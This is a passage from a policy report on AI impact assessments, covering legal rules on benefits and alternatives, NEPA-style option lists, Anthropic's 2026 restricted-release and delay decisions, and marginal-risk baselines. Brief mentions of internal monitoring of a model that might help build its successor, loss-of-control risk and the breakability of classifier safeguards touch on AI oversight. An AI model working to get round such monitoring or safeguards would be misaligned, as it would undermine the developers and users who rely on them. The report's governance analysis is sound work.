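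## What laws and official guidance require

For some assessments, a law or official policy determines whether benefits and alternatives must be covered, and the rules differ a lot. Suppose an organisation wants software that ranks job applicants. A US federal agency may have to compare the software with its present hiring process. A company in California may have to weigh the benefits against the risks to applicants' privacy. Under the EU's AI Act, a public employer would only have to describe the risks.

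### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the current rules for federal agencies. Its Memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI. An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

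Before using such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment that states the expected benefit, supports it with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and compares it with the agency's existing process. The assessment must also cover the potential impacts of using or not using AI, the direct costs and any expected savings. A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and must sign the assessment.

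An agency that wanted to use software to rank job applicants might report that its recruiters take 30 days to draw up a shortlist and that the software would take five and lead to equally good hires. This compares the software with the no-action option. The agency would not have to consider other alternatives, such as employing more recruiters or shortening the application form.

M-25-21 also has no rule for weighing benefits against risks. Agencies must stop using a system if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, but they may use one that brings little benefit. The 2024 memo it replaced, M-24-10, said that agencies should not use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks, and that agencies without measurable benefits should show that AI suited the task better than alternative strategies.

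National security systems and intelligence agencies are exempt from the assessment, as are small, short pilot projects that the agency's chief AI officer has approved. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would obstruct critical operations or increase overall risks to safety or rights. Judging whether overall risks would increase requires a comparison of risks much like the one Graham and Wiener argued for.

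The simplest way for an agency to avoid documenting an AI system's benefits is to decide that the system is not high-impact. Under M-25-21, AI used for pre-employment screening is presumed to be high-impact when its output is a principal basis for the decision. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, said that AI uses that support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If recruiters treat the software's ranking as one input among several, the hiring agency may never have to document the software's benefits.

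### California's privacy rules

California comes closest to legally requiring businesses to weigh benefits against risks. Its privacy statute, as quoted in a California Privacy Protection Agency board paper (CPPA, 2023), covers businesses whose use of personal information presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security. They must identify the benefits to themselves, consumers, other stakeholders and the public, and weigh them against the potential risks to consumers' rights. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the activity if the risks outweigh the benefits.

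The regulations that put this into practice took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses must complete a risk assessment before they begin a high-risk activity, and must give the report to the agency or the state's attorney general on demand (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). The rules cover many uses of AI. In one of the regulator's examples, an employer videotapes job interviews and lets emotion-recognition software decide whom to hire without human involvement.

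Businesses have to identify each benefit in "non-generic terms", according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. For example, an employer presumably couldn't write "better hiring", but could write that the software would cut the average wait for an interview from 20 days to eight. The benefits a business has to identify already include its own profit from the activity, so the agency deleted a separate sentence on monetary benefits from an earlier draft as redundant.

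Two other changes to the draft made the weighing much harder to check. The agency stopped requiring businesses to document the benefits and the negative effects on privacy in the risk assessment report, in order to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". A business must still identify both, but if an official demands the report, it may describe the activity's purpose and safeguards and omit the benefits that supposedly justify it. The agency also rewrote a section that would have prohibited activities whose risks outweighed their benefits, and the final version only repeats the goal in the statute.

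The regulations do not require businesses to compare alternatives. An employer could therefore show that emotion-recognition software does more good than harm without asking whether a structured interview would work as well and intrude less.

### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and covers benefits, alternatives and the weighing of both. It lists outcomes that organisations should achieve under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is revising the 2023 version.

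NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) covers benefits in its map function. One outcome, Map 3, is that an organisation understands a system's expected benefits and costs "compared with appropriate benchmarks". The organisation documents the potential benefits and the potential costs of errors, including non-financial costs. Under Map 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and size of each beneficial or harmful impact. It should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about designing, developing or deploying the system.

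Under Manage 2.1, part of the manage function, organisations should consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when deciding what resources they need to manage risk. The accompanying playbook suggests setting up a process for considering manual and semi-automated methods. Its page on this function, NIST's *Manage*, also describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice, and warns that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem.

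NIST does not say how to weigh benefits against risks or what should happen if the risks are greater. Its framework also includes a fixed limit: an organisation should show that a system's residual risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. An assessor who follows it would record both benefits and harms for each group. Because it is guidance, it has no pass mark, and an organisation can follow it fully and still deploy a system that does more harm than good. It is most useful for structuring a document and making sure that no affected group is missing.

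### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act works largely like product-safety law, and its main assessment duties concern only risk. Article 9 requires companies that develop "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring and credit scoring, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must reduce these risks as far as technically feasible through design, add controls for those they cannot eliminate, and then judge the remaining risk acceptable.

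The Act does not define "acceptable", and Article 9 does not mention benefits. The EU's regulation on medical devices does mention them. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. This explicit rule weakens the argument a developer might make that "acceptable" leaves room for benefits because people accept larger risks for larger benefits. A company that sells AI for diagnosing cancer has to address benefits because of the medical device regulation rather than Article 9.

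Article 27 requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use the system;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
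- how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs.

A city government could complete this assessment for its applicant-ranking software without saying why it wants the software or how it hires people now. Data protection law partly fills the gap. If the city must also do a data protection impact assessment, it has to consider whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate. It would struggle to call the software necessary if a less intrusive method worked as well.

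Elsewhere in the Act, Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. Article 5 largely bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions, for example to find a missing child. Before relying on an exception, authorities must consider how serious the harm would be if they did not use the system, and the consequences for everyone whose rights it affects. This is the Act's clearest requirement to compare using a system with not using it.

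The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for Articles 9 and 27. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, with a latest start date of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Authors should therefore check the amended timetable before planning an assessment.

### Whether benefits can make a systemic risk acceptable

Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. Companies can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

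A signatory decides in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and adding a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It must also send regulators a report justifying its conclusion.

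A signatory cannot use a model's benefits to justify accepting a risk in this process. For example, writing that "the model could allow a catastrophe, but it will speed up medical research" would not show that the risk is acceptable. The signatory can still consider benefits when it sets its tiers and when it chooses between options that all pass, but the chapter does not require it to record either judgement.

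Benefits that reduce the risk being assessed are harder to classify. The chapter lists the balance between attackers and defenders among the factors that affect systemic risk. The developer of the model that is very good at finding software flaws could therefore probably count the break-ins that maintainers prevent with the model's help, as long as it presented them as part of its estimate of cyberattack risk, but it could not count the money the maintainers save.

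### Templates that ask whether AI is needed

Some governments want officials to justify using AI before they assess its risks. In the Australian government's AI impact assessment tool, officials first describe the problem their agency wants to solve, then outline non-AI alternatives and explain the expected benefits. These questions come before the risk ratings, so officials have to answer them even for projects that turn out to be low-risk.

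UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment is a questionnaire mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. It prompts them to consider whether a method without an algorithm could achieve the same goal. This follows from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, under which governments should be able to justify both the choice to use AI and the choice of method.

These questions take little effort to answer and come early enough to change a decision. But neither template sets a standard of evidence that would prevent poor answers. An official whose department has already chosen a supplier, for example, can dismiss the alternatives in a sentence.

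### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who follows it | Benefits | Alternatives | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | US federal agencies, for high-impact AI | Required | Existing process only | No test |
| California privacy regulations | Businesses, for high-risk uses of personal information | Required, in specific terms | Not required | Stated goal, but may be missing from the report |
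| NIST framework | Anyone, voluntarily | Recommended | Non-AI methods | Recommended |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Anyone, voluntarily | Recommended | Not a main element | No pass mark |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Developers of high-risk systems | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers that sign it | Not required | Not required | Not required |
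| Australian assessment tool | Australian government agencies | Included | Non-AI methods | No test |

Rules about how an organisation uses AI usually cover benefits, but product-safety rules usually do not. The main exception is Article 27, which governs use but does not cover benefits, perhaps because it belongs to a product-safety law. Alternatives get less attention than benefits. US environmental review requires a comparison of several options, but none of the binding rules for companies in the table does.

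The EU's approach is a version of the fixed limit, in which somebody else has already weighed the benefits. This is reasonable for hiring software, because lawmakers debated which uses to ban, regulate or leave alone. It is less convincing for systemic risks, because the developer sets its own acceptance criteria. The developer may be the only party that has weighed the benefits, and it does not have to explain how it did so.

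Still, nothing in these rules stops a developer that signs the Code from publishing a separate comparison of its options.

### How well organisations comply

The best evidence comes from US federal agencies, which had until April 3, 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported very uneven results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others. NASA said that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

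Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems. The Department of Energy decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. These decisions may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and differed substantially in how many they called high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They probably do not all apply the definition the same way.

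The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the internal list of AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The list had 126 entries as of June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that over 25 per cent of them omitted the AI's expected benefit to the agency, although the instructions for the list called for it. The IRS had suspended its quality checks after staff cuts, and officials said they preferred an incomplete entry to none. These entries are much shorter than impact assessments, so the IRS may have considered benefits that it did not list, but managers using the list to compare projects could not see them.

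In a later audit, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed five high-impact AI systems that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that followed older guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. All five were already in use, more than a year after OMB issued M-25-21. The IRS promised to complete the assessments by November 2026. Five systems at one agency are too few for a general estimate, but the IRS has used AI for many years and has an AI governance team, so agencies with less experience may well do worse.

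These audits checked whether documents existed and were complete. They did not test whether the benefits agencies recorded were real, or whether an assessment ever led an agency to choose a different option.

Much less is known about private companies. In California, businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess some activities that were already under way when the rules took effect. Their first submissions to the regulator are due on April 1, 2028, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025). Businesses will have to report how many assessments they carried out and which kinds of personal information those assessments involved, but not the benefits they claimed.

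## Listing the alternatives to a deployment

The main AI rules do not require companies to compare alternatives, so a developer that wants to compare them has to borrow a method from another field, such as US environmental review or the search for safer chemicals. In both fields, the assessor states a purpose, lists ways of achieving it along with the option of doing nothing, and removes the unworkable ones, giving reasons.

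### Environmental impact statements

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a mine. The statement must cover alternatives to the action. Courts at first read this duty broadly. *Major Cases Interpreting the National Environmental Policy Act* describes a 1972 ruling on oil and gas leases off Louisiana. Because the leases were part of a coordinated plan to deal with a broad problem, the court held that the Interior Department had to consider other ways of dealing with that problem, including measures it had no power to adopt.

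Government-wide rules issued in 1978 required agencies to consider taking no action and to explain briefly why they had eliminated any alternative from detailed study. According to *NEPA Basics and Interrelationship with Other Environmental Laws*, an alternative counted as reasonable if it was technically and economically practical, whether or not the applicant liked it. Courts could enforce these requirements, and in 2005 a federal appeals court held that an impact statement is inadequate if it leaves a viable alternative unexamined.

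In 2023 Congress wrote more of this into the statute, which now requires agencies to present a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. Agencies must also analyse any negative environmental effects of taking no action. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that this clause in effect emphasises the benefits of going ahead. An agency reviewing a wind farm, for instance, would have to describe the pollution from the power stations that would otherwise keep running.

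Two changes in 2025 weakened outside control over the lists. In February the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that had issued the government-wide rules, withdrew them after an order from President Trump. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final and explains that the council may never have had the power to bind other agencies without a presidential order. In May the Supreme Court told lower courts to give "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions. Agencies must still present alternatives, but each now follows its own procedures, and opponents will probably find it harder to persuade a court that a list is too short.

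The 1978 duty to give reasons for dropping an option no longer applies across the government, but AI developers would benefit from copying it. Giving reasons takes a sentence or two per option and lets readers challenge omissions they would otherwise not notice.

### Safer chemicals and solution-focused risk assessment

Chemical alternatives assessment begins with a substance that somebody wants to replace. The National Research Council's *A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (2014) sets out a 13-step procedure. The assessor works out what the chemical does in the product and what a replacement would have to do, then looks for candidates. Next, the assessor compares the candidates' physical properties, their toxicity to people and wildlife, and how much exposure each would cause. The assessor also considers the effects of making and disposing of each candidate, and may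 also study performance and cost. If no candidate is acceptable, researchers try to design a new one.

The procedure is meant to prevent "regrettable substitution", in which a company replaces a known hazard with something just as bad. For example, some manufacturers replaced bisphenol A, a chemical that can interfere with hormones, with the closely related bisphenol S, which turned out to have similar effects.

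How the assessor describes the function largely determines which alternatives they find. Bisphenol A was widely used in till receipts because it helps text appear when a printer heats the paper. A paper manufacturer looking for another chemical that does this will find closely related chemicals, while a shop that only wants to give customers a record of what they bought could email it.

Adam Finkel, a former head of health standards at the US workplace safety agency, applied similar thinking to risk assessment in general. His *Solution-Focused Risk Assessment* (2011) proposed that analysts begin with possible solutions and estimate what each would achieve, instead of studying a hazard at length and then setting an exposure limit. Like the National Research Council's 2009 committee, he expected this to show analysts how much detail they needed. He also argued that exposure limits often define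 an acceptable level of risk without specifying who will do what differently. Officials who think about solutions may also notice one that reduces several risks at once. In 2018, Finkel and colleagues tried the approach on dengue fever, comparing genetically engineered mosquitoes with conventional ways of controlling the insects that carry it.

When options are identified early, people may become attached to the first solutions they think of, and analysts may neglect hazards that none of those solutions would affect. A developer should therefore revisit its list of alternatives whenever testing reveals a new hazard.

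### Whether required lists change decisions

The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains that the act requires thorough analysis but leaves the choice to the agency, which need not pick the least harmful option. The analysis can therefore affect decisions only through what officials learn, through publicity or through the threat of a lawsuit. The Forest Service's move away from herbicides involved all three, so it is little evidence of what a list of alternatives would achieve where no court can enforce the requirement.

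Better evidence comes from US states that, in the 1990s, made manufacturers review their processes and plan ways to reduce toxic chemicals, generally without making them carry out the plans. Lori Bennear compared factories inside and outside these states in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Factories covered by the laws cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution in the first place. Having to look for alternatives may have led managers to find some worth adopting. But many of these laws also required companies to report to the state, and the states that passed them may have differed in other ways.

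Listing alternatives could well have less effect on AI companies than on factories. A factory manager who finds a cheaper, cleaner solvent has good reason to switch, but an AI company may have less reason to choose a safer way to release a model if it is also less profitable.

### Building the list for an AI model

The developer of the model discussed earlier, which is very good at finding software flaws, could state its purpose as "help maintainers repair serious flaws before criminals exploit them". This allows for methods other than a release, whereas only a release would "make our new model available to customers". The company presumably also wants revenue, and should list this as a separate aim so that readers can see when an option would protect the public equally well but earn less.

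The no-action option also needs a description. Without the model, maintainers and criminals would both keep using their present tools, and perhaps other companies' models. Deciding how to treat those other models is part of setting the baseline.

The developer can then look for other ways to serve the purpose. Most of the possibilities for an AI model fall under one of these headings:

| Option | For the flaw-finding model | What the developer must specify |
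|---|---|---|
| No release | Store or delete the model | Who can still reach the weights |
| Delay | Release it after further work | What stops, and what would end the delay |
| Internal use | Staff search for flaws and report them to maintainers | Who monitors the model, and whether it may help build its successor |
| Vetted users | Maintainers of important software get access | Who qualifies, and when access will widen |
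| General release with safeguards | Anyone can use it, but filters block attacks | How often filters fail, and which legitimate work they block |
| Open weights | Anyone can run and modify a copy | What happens if someone removes the safeguards |
| Less capable model | Release a version that is worse at writing attacks | How much defensive ability it loses |
| Non-AI method | Pay more people to review code | Cost, and how long it would take |

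Developers sometimes treat using a model internally as not deploying it, although internal use can carry serious risks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a model that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. It would be misleading to describe that arrangement as "no release".

Deploying a weaker model is also a realistic option. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy under which the company would weaken a model, or postpone its launch, if it could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. Non-AI methods, which NIST's framework also recommends considering, are the easiest to forget because the people making the list usually work on AI. Asking a few software maintainers what would help them most would be an easy way to find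 some.

Before screening the list, the developer should write down the criteria an option must meet. An option might have to serve the purpose at least partly, be lawful and technically possible, and keep the risk of mass death below a firm limit. The developer can also use cost as a criterion if it gives the figure, but it should not call an option "infeasible" merely because it would earn less.

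Each dropped option should stay in the document, with the reason for dropping it and what would change the developer's mind. An entry might read: "We dropped open weights because we could not withdraw the model if criminals misused it. We will reconsider if openly available models become as capable." If such models appear six months later, anyone can see that the reason no longer holds.

### Anthropic's release choices in 2026

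Anthropic faced much the same decision with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use on February 24, to assess whether the model might damage the company's own systems. By holding this review, the first of its kind at the company, Anthropic in effect treated internal use as a separate decision.

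In April Anthropic decided against a general release of the model and instead offered it to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic reasoned that the abilities that make the model useful to defenders would also speed up attacks if everyone had them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It had also concluded, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would have been low even under general release. Restricted access became attractive when Anthropic considered who would gain from the model's cyber abilities, and how soon.

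The system card's overview of the decision contrasts general availability with access for a small number of partners, but does not discuss a general release with the cyber abilities blocked. Elsewhere, the card mentions that Anthropic was still developing the safeguards it would need for later general releases, so this option may not have been ready. Listing it with that explanation would have told readers what Anthropic was waiting for.

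By June Anthropic had made that option workable. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a newer model that Anthropic released in two forms with the same weights. Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and lacks some of the safeguards. Fable 5 is for everyone and has additional classifiers, which are programs that detect requests about subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier detects such a request in Anthropic's apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user.

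The arrangement combines three options from the table: vetted users, general release with safeguards, and a less capable model. It restricts access by subject as well as by person, so a novelist or an accountant gets nearly the full model. People with legitimate work in the blocked subjects get less help. For example, an independent security researcher who is not a vetted partner gets roughly the help that Opus 4.8 could already give. Some risk also remains, since Anthropic judged the cyber safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

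If Anthropic had listed only "release" and "withhold" in April and permanently chosen one, it would have missed the arrangement it adopted two months later. Holding the model back still had a downside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" between February and June.

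### Delay as an option

"Delay" can mean postponing a model's training, its use inside the company or its release, and these have very different effects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced all three in a November 2026 essay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and it paused the general release of new frontier models.

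In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it as well as whether they do, which is a good reason to list several options. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft.

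The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the results as medians:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, if used throughout a period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
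| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The training delay has such a small effect mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, and calls its figures for the longest wait highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone a later milestone, the arrival of superintelligence, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support for its assumptions.

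Amodei gave better security and alignment as the main reasons for the training delay. If Anthropic protects its weights from theft before training a more powerful model, the delay may have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later. If the purpose is to give society more time to prepare, the delay achieves very little, and the longer waiting period looks much better. A developer that lists "delay" should therefore say what it expects to finish during that time.

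It should also say how outsiders could tell. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The disclosure makes it likely that a delay happened, but it doesn't show whether the safety work was finished. An outside evaluator could check that if Anthropic had defined the work beforehand.

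### How lists go wrong

A list can look complete and still contain only one serious option. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model lists three options: releasing it with no safeguards, deleting it, and releasing it with the safeguards already planned. Hardly anyone would choose either of the first two, so they make the planned release look moderate without comparing it to a serious alternative, such as giving maintainers early access. One remedy is to have each option described by someone who favours it. If the developer can't find anyone inside or outside the company to defend an option, it was probably included only to make the list look complete.

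The purpose can also rule out every competing proposal before screening begins. In the 1980s Burlington Air Express wanted to move its cargo hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to an airport in Toledo, Ohio, and the airport's owner asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve an expansion. The FAA's impact statement examined only two options in depth: approving the expansion and doing nothing. Opponents argued that it should have considered keeping the hub in Fort Wayne. A federal appeals court accepted the FAA's list in 1991, because the agency's aim was to help launch a cargo hub in Toledo and no other site would serve that aim. The court warned that agencies may not define a goal so narrowly that only one option can meet it, but critics of the decision would say that the FAA had done so.

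An AI company defines its purpose too narrowly if it gives it as "deploy our most capable model this quarter". A quick test is to remove the product's name and the date from the purpose and see whether new options appear. A purpose such as "benefit humanity" is too broad, because it allows more options than anyone could compare.

Taking no action leaves existing risks in place, though some lists of alternatives treat it as free of risk. In the invented estimates for the flaw-finding model, withholding the model enabled no break-ins and prevented none. Those zeros measure change from the current situation, so if criminals already break into 500 systems a year by exploiting such flaws, they will go on doing so.

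In other lists, taking no action appears as a disaster, so almost any other option looks prudent. In an essay from September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. On this view, the sensible course is between not building and building too fast. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the AI Futures Project favours a more specific option, which is to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume as slowly as possible if China refuses. Amodei may be right to reject this too, but the reasons would have to address the negotiations and the plan to resume.

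Slowing down would not necessarily give China the lead, either. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. If American companies released their models later, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even widen. This is one analyst's estimate, and ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or research methods to reduce the US lead. But it is enough to show that the consequences of holding back need their own estimate.

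## Choosing the baseline for measuring added risk

Marginal risk is the risk with a deployment minus the risk under the baseline, the state of the world the assessor compares the deployment with. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, regardless of what other systems exist.

In the invented estimates for the flaw-finding model, criminals already carry out 500 serious break-ins a year and general release would enable another 15. Compared with the present, its marginal risk is therefore 15 break-ins a year. (Counting the break-ins that repairs would prevent would make it negative.)

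Assessors should give the increase as a number of events or deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that catastrophes are too rare to estimate their probability well, but a comparison can be informative even when the absolute risk is uncertain. However, the estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline.

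### Four baselines

The table shows how three baselines change the result for the flaw-finding model. The figures are invented.

| Baseline | Break-ins under the baseline | Break-ins after general release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 350 | 515 | 165 |
| AI as of the end of 2023 | 360 | 515 | 155 |
| Best models now available | 500 | 515 | 15 |

Under the developer's limit of 20 break-ins a year, the release passes against today's models and fails badly against the other two baselines.

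A no-AI baseline shows how much AI has changed the danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from this baseline. It estimates each step of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice, and then estimates how much the models add. But this baseline doesn't separate one developer's contribution from everyone else's. In the table, other companies' models account for 150 of the 165 additional break-ins. The baseline will also get harder to use, since most recent crime data comes from a world in which criminals have AI. It doesn't help with loss of control over AI, because that risk would be zero without AI, so marginal and absolute risk are the same.

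If the baseline is a fixed past date, developers compare every release with the same point, so a gradual rise in risk is easy to see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives two objections in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that holds itself to the standard of 2023 may fall behind others that don't.

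Comparing a model with the best ones now available shows what its release would change, which is what someone choosing between release and delay needs to know, but it doesn't show the total risk. The comparison is also ambiguous, because "available" could mean models that anyone can download, models behind a company's filters, or models that only vetted partners can use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* asks whether a developer should count its own earlier models, which would let it raise its baseline with every release. The paper also considers counting models that competitors are expected to release soon, but warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

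The fourth baseline, which suits well-defined tasks, is the person or system that the AI would replace. For example, a company might find that its human reviewers wrongly approve 8 in every 100 faulty software repairs, while the model wrongly approves 5. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make such comparisons when nobody knows the right answers, for instance because the outcomes take years to appear. They note that people often regard a long-standing process as safe merely by convention. A comparison with such a process can therefore make a poor AI system look good.

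Comparing error rates can also hide a change in scale. If human reviewers see 1,000 faulty repairs a year and miss 8% of them, they let 80 through. A model that misses only 5% lets 1,000 through if it is so cheap that the company uses it on 20,000 faulty repairs a year.

A developer deciding whether to release a model should normally use the best models now available as its main baseline and say which ones it counted. It should also compare the model with those available on a fixed earlier date, because the main baseline cannot show whether risk has been rising.

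### What AI companies compare their models with

Companies often don't say which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about this. It distinguishes "pre-AI" baselines, which exclude modern AI systems and might include only the technology of 2023, from "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. It warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it reaches that level.

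Williams and colleagues looked more closely at comparisons with competitors. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of these explicitly or implicitly allowed such comparisons:

| Company | What the policy allowed in October 2025 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lowering safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and urge the US government to regulate |
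| OpenAI | Adjusting safeguards if another developer's model had "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts rigorously, not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence of this |
| Google DeepMind | Adjusting security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security | None specified |
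| Meta | Treating a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it | None specified |
| Microsoft | Considering what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | None specified |
| Amazon | Counting only help beyond publicly available research and tools, which might include other models | None specified |

The first three policies let a company relax a safeguard it would otherwise need. The other three build the comparison into the threshold, so a model might never reach it if similar models already exist. This is harder for outsiders to notice because the company has no change to announce.

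These clauses became broader over time. Under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic would consider loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score on defining risk tolerance partly because the September 2025 version of its framework allowed the company to justify deployment by comparing its added risk with competitors'. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic must now do extra reporting when it relies on marginal risk.

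### When a competitor's weak safeguards matter

The argument for these clauses is that if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards cost money and inconvenience honest users without stopping any crime.

To rely on this argument, a company must know that the other model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish all this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections. Anthropic will usually know less about a competitor's model, since companies keep some safeguards secret.

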